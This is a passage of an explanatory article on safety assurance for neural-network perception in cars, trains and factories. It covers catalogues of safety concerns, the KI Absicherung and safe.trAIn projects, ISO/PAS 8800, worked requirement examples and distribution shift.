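- **Plausibility.** The network may report pedestrians of impossible size or in places that physics rules out. Sämann and colleagues also include overconfidence here.
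- **Efficiency.** The network may need too much time, computing power or memory.

The line between generalisation and robustness is blurred. Sämann and colleagues treat a change of weather as a problem of generalisation and raindrops on a sensor as a problem of robustness, although a rainy day brings both. The distinction still matters because engineers might address the first problem by recording more rainy streets and the second by training on distorted images.

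Bosch's catalogue does not include efficiency, which affects safety because many mitigations need computing power that a car has to share among many functions. Hüger says the processing chain handles about 20 images per second, which leaves 50 milliseconds for each. If one network takes 20 milliseconds, three different networks that check one another would take 60 in sequence, and the system would fall behind. A team may then have to choose a smaller network or give up some redundancy.

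Sämann and colleagues distinguish inherited from acquired causes, by analogy with the nature-nurture debate. Inherited causes, which they accept as given, lie in the principles of current AI. These principles may not be able to produce anything like common sense. Acquired causes come from the developers' choices about the ODD, data, architecture and training, and they can make the inherited weaknesses worse. Sämann and colleagues count architecture as acquired because they think all architectures rest on the same principles. On this account, good development can reduce the five weaknesses but not remove them.

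They also distinguish errors of the network, which include answers that arrive too late, from failures of the whole driving system. This is the same as the distinction between output insufficiency and hazardous behaviour. Some mitigations act on the network to prevent errors, while others, such as a second sensor, act on the system so that a network error does not cause it to fail.

The mitigations, called safety mechanisms, follow the order of development. During design, engineers can combine several networks or sensors, or search automatically for architectures that score well on both safety and accuracy. For training, they can add adversarial examples or altered copies of images to the data, and choose a loss that gives more weight to pedestrians along the car's path. After training, they can correct the network's confidence values. During testing, they can use heatmaps, which mark the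 image regions that influenced a decision. A heatmap might show that the detector relies on only one part of the body and would miss a person when that part is hidden. In operation, a monitor can estimate the network's uncertainty or look for unfamiliar inputs.

Sämann and colleagues offer less for the last stage, maintenance. They suggest methods for adapting a network to a new camera, but make no recommendation for objects that did not exist when the network was trained. They also report that formal verification, which proves mathematically how a network behaves within some range of inputs, does not yet scale to state-of-the-art networks. They knew of no solid approach to measuring how well the data cover the range of possible inputs.

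Sämann and colleagues claim that their five categories cover the weaknesses of networks comprehensively, but they leave matching each weakness to particular mechanisms for future work. Some matches are easy to guess, such as adversarial training for robustness. But an ensemble of networks may improve robustness while reducing efficiency. Sämann and colleagues equate reducing the weaknesses with increasing safety, which is too simple if reducing one can worsen another.

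### Four weaknesses and the evidence against them

The other list starts from the safety case. In *Structuring the Safety Argumentation for Deep Neural Network Based Perception*, Schwalbe, Knie and colleagues (2020) name four weaknesses: black-box nature, simple performance issues, incorrect internal logic and instability. They derive safety requirements from these weaknesses, break the requirements down, and classify the evidence that could show a network meets them. Their worked example is again pedestrian detection.

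Black-box nature and instability correspond closely to Sämann's explainability and robustness. Incorrect internal logic is a separate idea, because a network can give the right answer for the wrong reason. A detector that has learned to look for pavements instead of people may do well on a test set in which most people are on pavements, so the usual scores won't reveal the problem. Gesina Schwalbe, then at the supplier Continental, later gave the example of checking whether a network that internally recognises a head also reports a person in the same place.

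The classification of evidence separates the kinds of measure that Bosch's table mixes. Schwalbe (2023), in *Methods for the Safety Assurance of Perception DNNs in AD* (AD stands for automated driving), presents it with four classes:

| Class of evidence | What engineers can show | What it can't settle alone |
|---|---|---|
| Creation | They followed specifications and guidelines for the network, the data and the training | Whether the resulting network works |
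| Verification | Tests, formal methods or inspection through a simpler stand-in model found that requirements hold | Whether the requirements and test data fit the real road |
| Validation | The system worked in conventional trials, such as an endurance run | What happens in situations that the trials did not include |
| Measures in the system | Monitors detect problems in the input, inside the network or in the output, and prevent harm | Whether the monitors miss the same cases as the network |

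The last column does not come from Schwalbe and colleagues (2020), but it suggests why they consider diverse evidence so important for neural networks. A good test result is more convincing if the developers can also show how they chose the data. A monitor can catch some cases that the tests missed.

Schwalbe (2023) adds conditions for the methods themselves. A method has to measure what the argument relies on, be known to work, and be applied correctly. Claims about performance also need a suitable metric, enough test data for statistical significance, and test data that represent the real conditions. A heatmap could easily fail the first condition, because showing which parts of the image influenced the network's output isn't enough to support an argument that the network understands what a pedestrian is.

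### One list from three

According to Hüger's talk, the project based its own list on these three. The talk groups the project's concerns into those about the network's characteristics, the data and the metrics. The definition of a safety concern is nearly the same as the broad one in Bosch's 2020 paper. Schwalbe's 2023 version keeps these groups and adds a fourth for efficiency, which does not fit any of the other three.

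| Group | Safety concern (Schwalbe 2023) | Related entries in the earlier lists |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Unreliable confidence | Bosch; Sämann (within plausibility) |
| Network | Brittleness | Bosch; Sämann (robustness); Schwalbe 2020 (instability) |
| Network | Incomprehensible behaviour | Bosch; Sämann (explainability); Schwalbe 2020 (black-box nature) |
| Network | Insufficient plausibility | Sämann |
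| Data | Poor labels | Bosch |
| Data | Poor separation of training and test data | Bosch |
| Data | Unrepresentative data | Bosch |
| Data | Inadequate specification of the ODD | Sämann (as an acquired cause) |
| Data | Distribution shift over time | Bosch; Sämann (within generalisation) |
| Data | Unknown behaviour in rare critical situations | Bosch |
| Metrics | Metrics that ignore safety | Bosch |
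| Other | Lack of efficiency | Sämann |

The merged list contains all nine of Bosch's concerns and three others. Brittleness and incomprehensible behaviour appear in all three sources, but the sources are not independent, so their agreement is weaker confirmation. Sämann was a co-author of the 2020 paper by Schwalbe and colleagues, as was Shervin Raafatnia, who had helped write Bosch's catalogue. Sämann, Schlicht and Hüger also thank two other members of the Bosch team for discussions. The lists come from one circle of German automotive engineers, so a weakness that this circle overlooked could easily be missing from all three.

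Two entries changed when the lists were merged. One was Sämann's "lack of generalisation", which is no longer listed as a concern because Hüger and Schwalbe treat it as a functional insufficiency that the concerns produce. This makes the causes clearer, since "the network does not generalise" describes a problem without explaining it.

Incorrect internal logic has no entry of its own. It is different from incomprehensible behaviour, the entry where engineers might look for it. A network that calls everything upright a pedestrian would be unsafe even though it is easy to understand. A network might also use the right features without anyone understanding how it works.

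### From a concern to a piece of evidence

Hüger reports that the partners developed and evaluated about 80 mechanisms, including adversarial training, ensembles of specialised networks, and Monte Carlo dropout, which estimates uncertainty by running many variations of a network on the same image. Nagel sorts the methods by how deeply they intervene in a network. External methods observe the network from outside, introspective methods measure what happens inside it, others change it, and a further class combines these approaches.

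For each concern, the partners wanted to connect a requirement, a metric, one or more methods, and evidence. Hüger applies this to brittleness. The requirement is that the network keeps its performance under reasonable perturbations, and engineers determine what is reasonable from the operational design domain (ODD), the data and the sensor specifications. If the ODD includes rain, the detector has to work in rain, but it doesn't have to work with a painted-over camera.

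The metric is performance under corruption, meaning how many pedestrians the network still finds when engineers distort the test images with effects such as noise, blur or artificial rain. Hüger's two example methods are AugMix, which trains the network on mixtures of altered copies of each image, and a Wiener filter, which removes traces of an adversarial attack from an image before the network receives it. The evidence is the resulting change in the metric.

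A simple comparison like this can be informative, but an average can hide a serious weakness. Hüger's example tests AugMix on 14 kinds of corruption that did not occur in training. Suppose a detector finds 90% of pedestrians under 13 of them and only 20% in fog. The average is 85%, which looks acceptable even though the car should not be driving in fog. The partners would need a result for each kind of perturbation, along with estimates of how common and how strong each one is on the road.

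The two methods also need different metrics. AugMix targets effects such as noise and bad weather, while the Wiener filter mainly targets deliberate attacks, so a test with ordinary corruptions provides little evidence of how well the filter works against an attacker. If AugMix raises the detection rate in rain from 70% to 80%, the team has evidence that the method helps, but it still needs to argue that 80% is enough. The team must derive the required rate from the car's safety goals, taking into account which missed detections other sensors and the tracker can make up for.

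*An Integrated Approach to a Safety Argumentation for AI-Based Perception Functions* (Mock, Scholz and colleagues, 2021) describes the overall approach as risk-based. Safety engineers derive requirements for the network from the hazards, while machine-learning engineers start from the safety concerns and work toward measures and metrics. The evidence connects these two lines of work.

To make that meeting happen, the partners set up evidence workstreams in which a method developer, who knows the mechanism, worked with a "safety buddy" and a "test buddy". The developer might be satisfied with a better score on a public benchmark. The safety engineer would ask which requirement the improvement supports, and the test engineer would ask which images could show it and how many the team needs. It also helps that someone else plans the test, because the developer has an interest in the mechanism's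 success.

The process was supposed to give each mechanism a metric, a test strategy and a small diagram in goal structuring notation (GSN). A GSN diagram breaks a claim into smaller claims until each one is supported by a piece of evidence. For brittleness, the top claim could be that the detector works under all perturbations expected in the ODD, with separate branches for rain, noise and so on. Nagel's report contains a general GSN diagram for robustness and another from the brittleness workstream. It also contains a simplified robustness argument to which the partners applied Dempster–Shafer theory, a mathematical method for combining uncertain evidence that lets analysts assign some of the weight to "don't know". This option is useful for a neural network because it is easy to mistake having no evidence of a failure for having evidence that none will occur.

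### How ready the mechanisms were

Houben and colleagues surveyed the methods available in 2021. Their paper has 41 authors from 16 organisations, most of them partners in the project. They define a safety mechanism as a method that addresses one or more safety concerns in a feasible way, and sort the research into nine families.

| Family | Examples | Weakness addressed |
|---|---|---|
| Data set optimisation | Detecting outliers, choosing which images to label, altering images, finding corner cases | Poor performance on data unlike the training data; changes over time |
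| Robust training | Changed loss functions, training for unfamiliar domains | Sensitivity to common perturbations |
| Adversarial attacks and defences | Realistic attacks, defences against them | Malicious inputs |
| Interpretability | Visual analysis tools, heatmaps, simpler stand-in models | Incomprehensible behaviour |
| Uncertainty | Monte Carlo dropout, Bayesian networks, calibration | Overconfidence |
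| Aggregation | Ensembles, consistency over time | Overconfidence |
| Verification | Formal testing, black-box methods | Overconfidence |
| Architecture | Special building blocks, networks for several tasks | Need for fast decisions |
| Compression | Pruning, lower numerical precision | Need for fast decisions |

The pairing of methods with weaknesses is coarse in places. Houben and colleagues introduce verification together with overconfidence, but a proof that small changes to the input can't alter the output would help at least as much against brittleness. None of the families of methods addresses poor labels, leakage between training and test data, or metrics that ignore safety. Preventing these problems depends more on how a company organises its work than on algorithms, so machine learning researchers probably find them less attractive.

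Many of the methods were also far from ready for use in a pedestrian detector. Most research on detecting unfamiliar inputs dealt with classifying whole images. Houben and colleagues found only a few studies on semantic segmentation and wrote that nobody had studied the problem extensively for object detection, one of the project's main tasks. They considered it an open question whether the promising methods would work for object detection.

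Active learning has a similar problem. Developers pay for labels only on the images the network is likely to learn most from, often those where its predictions are most uncertain. In one segmentation method, people label sections of 128 by 128 pixels. It wasn't clear whether people could label such small sections well, and most of the studies were academic rather than tests in real data collection.

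Researchers define corner cases differently. Some use the term for any input on which a network makes a mistake. Others, such as Sämann and colleagues, mean complicated situations or small perturbations that confuse a network. Under the first definition, a collection of one network's corner cases is useful for improving that network but is a poor benchmark for another, which may fail on different inputs.

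To fit a network into a car, engineers compress it by removing some of its connections or storing its parameters with lower precision. The compressed network may respond differently to perturbations, so test results from the original are not direct evidence of how it will behave. Hüger lists a compression method that focuses on robustness, which suggests that the partners had considered this problem.

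Houben and colleagues conclude that most mechanisms target only one weakness, and that a complete safety argument will often need a variety of them. Combined mechanisms may interact, but 80 mechanisms form 3,160 possible pairs, too many to test them all. A team would have to choose a handful for a specific car and test that combination.

### The results of June 2022

The partners presented their results in Berlin on 23 June 2022. Fraunhofer IAIS announced that the project had created "an industry consensus for a methodological approach" to building evidence-based safety arguments. Two weeks later, the article *Assurance Methodology for In-vehicle AI* (Blank, 2022) still described the consensus as something "to be achieved", though it may have been written earlier. Even by Fraunhofer's account, the partners had agreed on how to construct a safety argument, not that a particular detector was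 safe.

Nagel reports that the partners defined 147 results, of which 81 were documents, 31 were software, 11 were neural networks, and the rest were data and computing tools. The documents included 14 guidelines and 13 evaluations. Fraunhofer IKS (2022), another Fraunhofer institute in the project, called the planned chain of reasoning "exemplary", and Nagel's report similarly presents parts of the argument for a worked example. A guideline shared by competing companies can be valuable because it gives developers and assessors something specific to criticise.

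There is little sign that the detectors themselves were good enough. Fraunhofer's *Reliable detection of pedestrians in road traffic*, which refers to the project, states that current networks and evaluation methods do not meet the usual safety expectations, such as a detection rate above 99%.

Demonstrating such a rate would not take an enormous test. If a detector finds every one of *n* independently chosen pedestrians, engineers can claim with 95% confidence that its detection rate is above 99% as soon as

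$$0.99^{n} < 0.05$$

which is the case from *n* = 299. A data set can easily contain that many people. It is much harder to find a detector that misses none of them, and to choose them so that they represent everyone whom the car will meet.

Fraunhofer suggests restricting the claim to conditions in which the network performs well. For example, the claim could cover only pedestrians who are between 50 centimetres and 2.5 metres tall, between 3 and 50 metres away, and less than half hidden. Under the braking assumptions from the emergency-brake example, a car travelling at about 73 km/h can stop within 50 metres. The limit on hidden pedestrians is more troubling, because a child who steps out between parked cars may be more than half hidden until the last moment. Excluding this child from the claim does not make the street any safer, so another part of the system has to deal with the case,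 perhaps by slowing the car when it passes parked cars.

The project's scope was too narrow to settle this. Nagel explains that it covered individual AI functions, while a sister project worked on validating the whole chain of functions in an automated vehicle. The two were supposed to be combined to produce the safety goals for the complete car. The announcement by Fraunhofer IAIS gives no failure rate for any detector and mentions no outside assessor who had accepted the argument. It says the results would go to ASAM, an organisation that develops standards for the car industry, and to the committee writing ISO/PAS 8800.

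## A rail catalogue and the road-vehicle standard ISO/PAS 8800

In December 2024, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, the specification that the KI Absicherung partners had planned to contribute to. That year, engineers from Siemens, the Technical University of Munich and Fraunhofer IKS applied a list of safety concerns to a driverless regional train. They work from the list toward evidence, whereas ISO/PAS 8800 works from the safety requirements of the whole vehicle down to the learned component. At that level, it considers safety concerns as possible reasons for not meeting a requirement.

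### Requirements with a yes-or-no answer

In *Landscape of AI safety concerns*, Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues (2024) address when a concern is sufficiently mitigated, a question the Bosch paper had left open. They keep Bosch's broad definition of a safety concern and derive verifiable requirements from each concern, which the evidence either meets or fails. If the evidence meets them all, they consider the absence of that concern demonstrated. "Absence" is a strong word, because no network is robust against everything, and meeting the requirements shows that a weakness stays within limits the team chose.

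The method has four steps. A team of AI, safety and railway experts first chooses the relevant concerns. A project that uses only real images, for example, can drop the concern about synthetic data. The team then breaks each concern down into goals that are specific enough to measure. Fog and heavy rain matter for a train but hardly for a vehicle inside a factory, so "lack of robustness" leads to different goals for each. Next, the team turns the goals into verifiable requirements. Finally, engineers measure whether the network meets them. If it doesn't, they apply a mitigation and measure again.

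Some requirements don't involve measuring the network. To address the concern of poor design choices, Schnitzer and colleagues suggest requiring at least *n* independent experts to review and approve the reasons for the design, with a larger *n* for more critical systems.

The result is a table in which each row links a concern to a stage of the life cycle, a requirement, a metric or mitigation, and a part of the system. Engineers collecting data can filter it for everything they have to do at that stage. The format follows IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety, whose annexes recommend specific measures for specific problems. Schnitzer and colleagues supply the columns, and each project fills in the rows. They give example measures for three concerns and leave every numerical threshold to the developer.

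### One concern from name to evidence

Schnitzer and colleagues use a track detector as their case study, a segmentation network that marks which pixels of a camera image belong to the railway track. One of the three concerns they work through is "problems with synthetic data". Railways have few real images of accidents and similar dangerous scenes, so developers generate artificial ones. They call the difference between artificial and real images the reality gap.

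They break the concern into two goals. The first is that the detector performs about equally well on real and artificial images, which leads to the requirement

$$|PI(D_{\text{real}}) - PI(D_{\text{synth}})| \le \varepsilon$$

*PI* is a performance indicator, *D* stands for the two sets of images, and ε is the largest difference the team accepts. For the track detector, the indicator is the mean intersection over union (IoU), the area covered by both the predicted and the true track divided by the area covered by at least one of them. With ε = 0.05, a detector that scores 0.88 on artificial images and 0.85 on real ones passes. A detector that scores 0.55 on both would also pass, so the team needs a separate requirement for the performance itself. The two sets must also contain similar weather and objects. If all the real images are sunny and the artificial ones rainy, the effect of the rain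 could hide the reality gap or be mistaken for one.

The second goal is for the network to process both kinds of image similarly, because the first comparison depends so much on the chosen images. Engineers record how strongly the neurons in certain layers respond to each set and calculate the distance between the two distributions of responses. If the distance exceeds a second threshold, they treat the artificial images as questionable.

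Both comparisons need real images, but artificial images were generated because real ones were lacking. A team can compare ordinary scenes, but it then has to assume that the result also holds for a person lying on the track. Schnitzer and colleagues report no measurements for the detector and don't claim that these metrics would be sufficient. The case study shows how to write requirements for a concern, but not whether a real detector would meet them.

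The other two concerns are inaccurate labels and lack of robustness. For example, some labellers might mark only the metal rails and others the whole track. One requirement limits the harm that wrong labels can do. To check this, engineers train the same network twice, once on accurate labels and once on deliberately spoiled ones, and compare the results on clean test images. The comparison applies to the real detector only if the engineers train that detector in the same way.

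The project's risk analysis rated a deliberate attack on the network as very unlikely, so the only robustness requirement for attacks is a written argument for leaving them out, which the experts must approve. Each natural disturbance, such as sensor noise, bad light or dust on the lens, gets its own test set and threshold. Engineers make many of these test sets by altering real images, so the evidence for robustness depends on closing the reality gap.

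### The results of safe.trAIn

The case study comes from safe.trAIn, a German research project that ran from January 2022 to March 2025, according to Fraunhofer. It concerns a regional train that drives without staff on board and must detect obstacles on the track. Thomas and Conrad (2025) report in *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains* that the project considered a 1% probability of failure on demand an appropriate target, meaning the system may fail in one of every hundred situations in which it is needed.

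Comparing the train with a human driver doesn't give a clear target either. Thomas and Conrad describe a simple estimate that drivers make one error per thousand hours, which would imply demanding targets for a perception system. But recent studies suggest that drivers can avoid only 30% of collisions with obstacles, even in good visibility. This is presumably partly because trains take a long distance to stop, so the 30% doesn't directly measure how well drivers see.

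*Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems* (Zeller and Schnitzer, 2025) lists the project's 22 safety concerns and how far it got with each.

| Safety concerns (project's numbers) | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Inadequate specification of the ODD (1) | A defined process for writing and maintaining the ODD | Method available |
| Poorly planned performance requirements (2), insufficient documentation (3), untrustworthy data source (6), poorly understood data (7), poor design choices (13) | Reviews and documentation | Methods available |
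| Unsuitable degree of transparency (4) | Documentation and a user manual | Method available |
| Hardware issues (5) | Tests on the target hardware, including running time | Method available |
| Discriminatory bias (8), inaccurate labels (9), insufficient representation (10), inappropriate data splitting (11) | Methods for checking data quality, some of which need expert judgement | Methods available |
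| Over- and underfitting (14), lack of explainability (15), lack of robustness (17) | Training curves, performance analyses, explainability evaluations, robustness tests | Methods available |
| Integration issues (19) | Established practice for safety-critical software | Method available |
| Operational data issues (20) | Field tests, or running the function during normal service without letting it act | Method available |
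| Problems with synthetic data (12) | Measures of the reality gap | Mitigation not demonstrated |
| Unreliability in corner cases (16) | Would need ways to find corner cases and to detect unfamiliar scenes reliably | Mitigation not demonstrated |
| Uncertainty (18) | Would need proof that each kind of uncertainty is low enough, and monitoring in operation | Not addressed in the project |
| Data drift (21) | Monitoring methods from the literature | Not applied in the project |
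| Concept drift (22) | None | Judged irrelevant |

Safe.trAIn paired 17 of the 22 concerns with suitable methods, a much fuller set than the Landscape paper provides. But Zeller and Schnitzer give no thresholds or measured scores for the 17, so "method available" does not mean a detector has passed. Seven of the 17 are addressed mainly through process and documents rather than tests of a network.

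The four open concerns include some of the hardest to deal with. Three involve differences between the images in use and those in development, and the fourth is whether the network's uncertainty is reliable. Zeller and Schnitzer know of no publication that sufficiently demonstrates the absence of the reality gap, although their own project had developed a theoretical argument for its absence.

Zeller and Schnitzer consider concept drift irrelevant because the obstacles won't change much during the life of a train, and humans won't evolve. This is reasonable for the concept of a human, but people's clothes and vehicles do change. If electric scooters become common near level crossings, the camera will capture images unlike the training data. They would probably count this as data drift, which is one of the four open concerns.

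The project ended with an example safety case for certain functions of the train. Fraunhofer IKS's *safe.trAIn* describes how the institute's researchers led the work in goal structuring notation. According to DIN's *safe.trAIn*, a summary by the German standards institute, the partners developed the driverless system as a concept and validated it in a virtual test field. VDE, a German electrical engineering association, initiated two specifications, one for terminology and one for the operational design domain of trains. The partners did not put a driverless train into service. Digitale Schiene Deutschland (2026) describes a separate project that has equipped two real trains, but for driving without staff to and from sidings rather than for passenger service.

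### What ISO/PAS 8800 covers

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), is a publicly available specification (PAS), a format that lets ISO publish earlier than with a full International Standard. It applies to safety-related systems with AI in series-production road vehicles except mopeds, and focuses on machine learning in general rather than on deep neural networks. It addresses the risk that a vehicle behaves dangerously because of output insufficiencies, systematic errors or random hardware errors in an AI element, such as a trained network.

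ISO sells the full text of ISO/PAS 8800 but makes the scope and contents list public. The final draft's contents list includes clauses on assurance arguments, safety requirements, design measures, data and testing. About four pages cover restricting output insufficiencies, about one covers metrics and thresholds, and about four cover examples of architectural and development measures.

The contents list doesn't show the requirements, so outsiders have to rely on people who work with the document. One of them is Richard Hawkins of the University of York, a co-author of the AMLAS guidance and a member of the British committee that mirrors the responsible ISO committee. His guide *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), published by the British standards body BSI, lists the requirements for each phase of development.

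By his account, developers deal with hardware faults and ordinary software faults under ISO 26262. For the rest, they write AI safety requirements. Each requirement must either come from outside the AI system, for example from the vehicle's safety analysis or a critical scenario, or address a triggering condition or root cause of a functional insufficiency. A list of safety concerns would help with the second kind because it contains candidate root causes. If the network meets a requirement for only some of its possible inputs, the developers must report this to whoever is responsible for the surrounding system.

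ISO also describes safety-related properties, which developers can use to argue that no unreasonable risk remains. *Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments*, a Fraunhofer IKS white paper by Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues, presents these properties as general ideas, such as robustness, without formal definitions. They resemble safety concerns stated positively, with robustness corresponding to the concern "lack of robustness". In the paper's example of turning a property into a requirement, the network may make at most 0.01% new errors when noise below a certain strength is added to clear images. To support this with 95% confidence, engineers would need about 30,000 independent images without a new error.

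For architectural and development measures, Hawkins describes duties for developers rather than a list of measures to choose from. Developers must justify their choice of AI technology, define "sufficient measures" for meeting the requirements and limiting the effect of remaining errors, and argue that the measures work. Thomas and Conrad call the specification's guidance on architecture generic. They think a single learned component reaches only a low level of safety integrity, so other parts of the system must compensate. Engineers could check a network with a conventional program, combine the outputs of several dissimilar networks by voting, monitor for unfamiliar inputs, or compare detections with a map.

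Zeller and Schnitzer criticise ISO/PAS 8800 for not specifying any AI safety requirements that a system must fulfil. Hawkins's list is consistent with this criticism, since it requires developers to set requirements and pass/fail criteria but gives no values. ISO/PAS 8800 therefore leaves developers to match mitigations to concerns and set the thresholds, although it gives examples of measures.

### The BSI traffic-sign example

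Hawkins applies the specification to a network that detects traffic signs on British roads. He begins with the vehicle's safety analysis, which sets how many stop signs the car may miss per 1,000 miles, a number he leaves open. From this he derives three requirements for the network:

- It must detect stop signs on the car's path in 95% of the frames in which one is within 80 metres.
- Where there is no stop sign, it must not report one. Hawkins's wording is ambiguous, but he presumably allows false reports in up to 1% of frames.
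- It must locate stop signs to within 1.2 metres.

The car has to be able to stop within the 80 metres. Under the braking assumptions in Bosch's emergency-brake example, it can do so from speeds of up to about 98 km/h. If it brakes more gently, at 3 metres per second squared, it can do so only from speeds of up to about 69 km/h. Hawkins explains that engineers have to make assumptions about speed and braking, but does not give his own.

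The first requirement also needs an addition. Suppose a car passes 100 stop signs, each visible in 20 frames, and the requirement allows the network to miss 100 of the 2,000 frames. If the network misses one frame of each sign, the car still recognizes every sign because it combines results from many frames. If the network misses five signs in all 20 frames, it still meets the requirement, but the car may run five stop signs. The original limit on missed signs would rule this out.

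At ten images per second, a detector that falsely reports a stop sign in 1% of images would do so every ten seconds on average. The car therefore has to wait for several detections before braking.

Hawkins then combines the three requirements into one for the machine-learning engineers, a mean average precision of at least 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 1. The score depends on missed signs, false reports and the position of the box, but the team still has to show that a network scoring 0.90 meets all three original requirements. This is difficult for position, because the score measures overlap in the image and the requirement is in metres. At 80 metres, an error of 1.2 metres is 1.5%, so if the car judged distance only from the height of the box, that height would have to be correct to about 1.5%. Many benchmarks accept a box that has an intersection over union (IoU) of only 0.5 with the true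 one.

A second requirement is that the network keeps this score under varying conditions. Hawkins lists four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of ambient light, obscured signs and damaged signs. The data are supposed to cover every viable one of the 1,728 combinations. His data set has about 52,000 images, an average of 30 per combination across all 43 classes of sign. He finds too few images with heavy rain and adds artificial ones, using generative AI for rain and glare and mathematical models for fog. People check random samples of the generated images. These checks are weaker evidence than the two comparisons in the rail method, and even with those comparisons, safe.trAIn could not show that there was no reality gap.

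The images come from Germany, so Hawkins removes signs that British roads don't have. The remaining images are relevant, but they don't include the British signs that Germany lacks. Another data requirement is an equal number of samples for every sign in the British regulations. Hawkins merges rare wildlife warnings into one class and removes surplus speed-limit signs to balance the classes he has, but a real project would have to record the missing signs.

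For the final test, people who didn't develop the network assemble separate data, including combinations that are difficult for human drivers. The team then increases artificial haze until the network's score falls below 0.90. The selected network meets the requirement up to a haze level of 0.5. This level is an image-processing setting, so someone still has to work out how much real fog it represents. If real fog can be worse than that, the team may need more data or a different design, or the vehicle's developers may have to restrict driving in fog.

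Hawkins's example covers one iteration of a process that a real project would repeat many times, and it doesn't address all the requirements in the specification. Its thresholds are illustrative. It pairs measures with requirements rather than with a list of concerns.

### Use in a factory, and a revision

Kurzidem and colleagues used the same life cycle outside the car industry. Their network monitors the area around a robot arm and has to stop the arm when a person comes near. They consider mean average precision unsuitable because it hides safety-critical errors, so they count missed people instead. Two teams working with the same specification could therefore choose opposite approaches to the central metric.

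Their detector missed 1,897 of 7,532 people in a deliberately difficult test set, about 25%. The safety standards for machines led them to a limit of 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour. They calculate that nine consecutive frames are enough, because

$$0.2518^{9} \approx 4 \times 10^{-6} < 10^{-5}$$

This holds only if the errors in the nine frames are independent, as they point out, but their own examples suggest otherwise. The detector had trouble with someone bending down to tie a shoe and with someone hidden behind a box, and such a person will look much the same in the next frame. The calculation also compares a probability per nine frames with a limit per hour. If the camera took ten images per second and someone was always in the area, an hour would contain 4,000 groups of nine frames, and the expected number of complete misses would be about 0.016, more than 1,000 times the limit.

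Kurzidem and colleagues supplement this calculation with other measures. They use three cameras to detect hidden people and a conventional motion detector to detect people in unusual poses, though it would still miss someone lying unconscious on the floor. They suggest more varied training data to handle unexpected clothing, such as a fire protection suit. Bosch's 2020 table contained similar pairs of weaknesses and mitigations, but the team had to find these through its own tests.

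ISO already lists ISO/PAS 8800 as due for revision. In February 2026, ISO (2026) registered proposals for a new two-part version, still as a publicly available specification. By 16 March, the status code for the second part, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence — Part 2* (ISO, 2026), marked it as an abandoned proposal. Meanwhile, ISO had received proposals for a series of full International Standards, beginning with *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* (ISO, 2026) on definitions and *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* (ISO, 2026) on general requirements. Their scope refers to "AI errors" instead of listing output insufficiencies, systematic errors and hardware errors separately. In June 2026, the proposed standard on general requirements was still at the first stage of ISO's process, so for now developers work with the 2024 text.

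## Distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the images a network receives in use and the images used to develop it. It can make a network perform worse in use even if the network passed every test its developers set. In the rail project safe.trAIn, three of the four concerns that remained open were about such differences.

### What can differ

Let *p*(x, y) be the probability that an image x occurs together with the correct answer y. There is one such distribution for the development data and another for operation, and distribution shift means that the two are not the same. Either of them can be split into two factors:

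$$p(x, y) = p(x)\,p(y \mid x)$$

In covariate shift, only the input distribution p(x) changes. For example, the car may drive in fog more often than the test cars did, but the correct label for each image stays the same. In concept shift, p(y | x) changes, so the same image has a different correct label. This happens when a labelling guideline moves riders of electric scooters from the class "pedestrian" to a class of their own. Both distributions can also change at once. The data drift and concept drift on safe.trAIn's list are these two kinds of shift when they happen over time.

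*Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) lists another type, label shift, in which some classes become more or less common while each class looks the same as before. Suppose 80% of distant pedestrians and 20% of distant posts appear as a blurred upright shape. On suburban roads, where one in ten of these objects is a pedestrian, such a shape has a 31% chance of being a person. In a city centre, where half of them are pedestrians, the chance is 80%. A network trained in the suburbs could therefore dismiss the shape as a probable post in the city centre, where it is usually a person.

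### Where the difference comes from

Some data already differs from real driving conditions when the car goes on sale. The test cars may have driven too little at night or skipped a region. Willers and colleagues also mention manufacturing tolerances, which leave the camera in each car at a slightly different position and angle.

In other cases the data were adequate at first, but the world then changed. Abrecht and colleagues point out that such changes happen on different time scales. Seasons change within months, sensors degrade over years, and new vehicles appear at unpredictable times. Many detection data sets contain no electric scooters, so a detector trained on them would generally classify scooter riders as pedestrians. That may be harmless for emergency braking, but a planner that assumes walking speed could mispredict the rider's motion.

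The third source is the way developers capture and process the data. Even if a team records the right streets in the right weather, its camera, lens or lidar sampling rate may differ from the one in the car. Normalising pixel values differently or using artificial images has a similar effect. If the mismatch is in the training data, the network may not learn the features it needs. If it is in the test data, developers get a wrong estimate of performance in the field and may not realise it. Abrecht and colleagues add that deliberately mixing cameras can be useful because it adds variety to the training data and tests robustness.

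These sources can overlap. A team that records only in summer has a gap in its training data from the start, but the gap has no effect until the first winter.

### A detector that gets worse without changing

Suppose a pedestrian detector has a recall of 0.95 in dry weather and 0.70 in fog. In the test data 2% of the pedestrians are in fog, and in operation 15% are. Overall recall is the average of the two values, weighted by how common each condition is:

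$$\text{Test: } 0.98 \times 0.95 + 0.02 \times 0.70 = 0.945$$

$$\text{Operation: } 0.85 \times 0.95 + 0.15 \times 0.70 = 0.9125$$

The detector misses 87.5 of every 1,000 pedestrians in operation, compared with 55 in the test. Its recall drops by only about three points, but its misses increase by 59%, even though its parameters have not changed. Fog accounts for 11% of the misses in the test and 51% in operation.

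Engineers can correct for this kind of shift if they know how common fog is. When a share *f* of the pedestrians is in fog, the recall is 0.95 − 0.25*f*. The detector would meet a safety requirement of 0.93 only if *f* were at most 8%.

The correction depends on recall in fog, the least certain number in the calculation. A test set of 1,000 pedestrians contains only 20 in fog. If the detector finds 14 of them, a recall of 0.70, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.46 to 0.88, and the overall recall in operation could be from about 0.88 to 0.94. The correction also assumes that fog on the road is like fog in the test data. If it is denser, 0.70 is too high.

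### Clear-weather networks in fog, rain, snow and darkness

Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2021), in *ACDC*, measured how networks trained on clear-weather city images perform in fog, rain and snow and at night. They selected 4,006 images, about 1,000 per condition, from videos they recorded in Switzerland. Each recording contained only one condition, and they kept the parts where it was intense. Labellers marked the same 19 classes as in Cityscapes, the clear-weather data set. When they could not tell what a region showed, they consulted the video and a picture of the same place on a clear day. Labelling an image took 3.3 hours on average.

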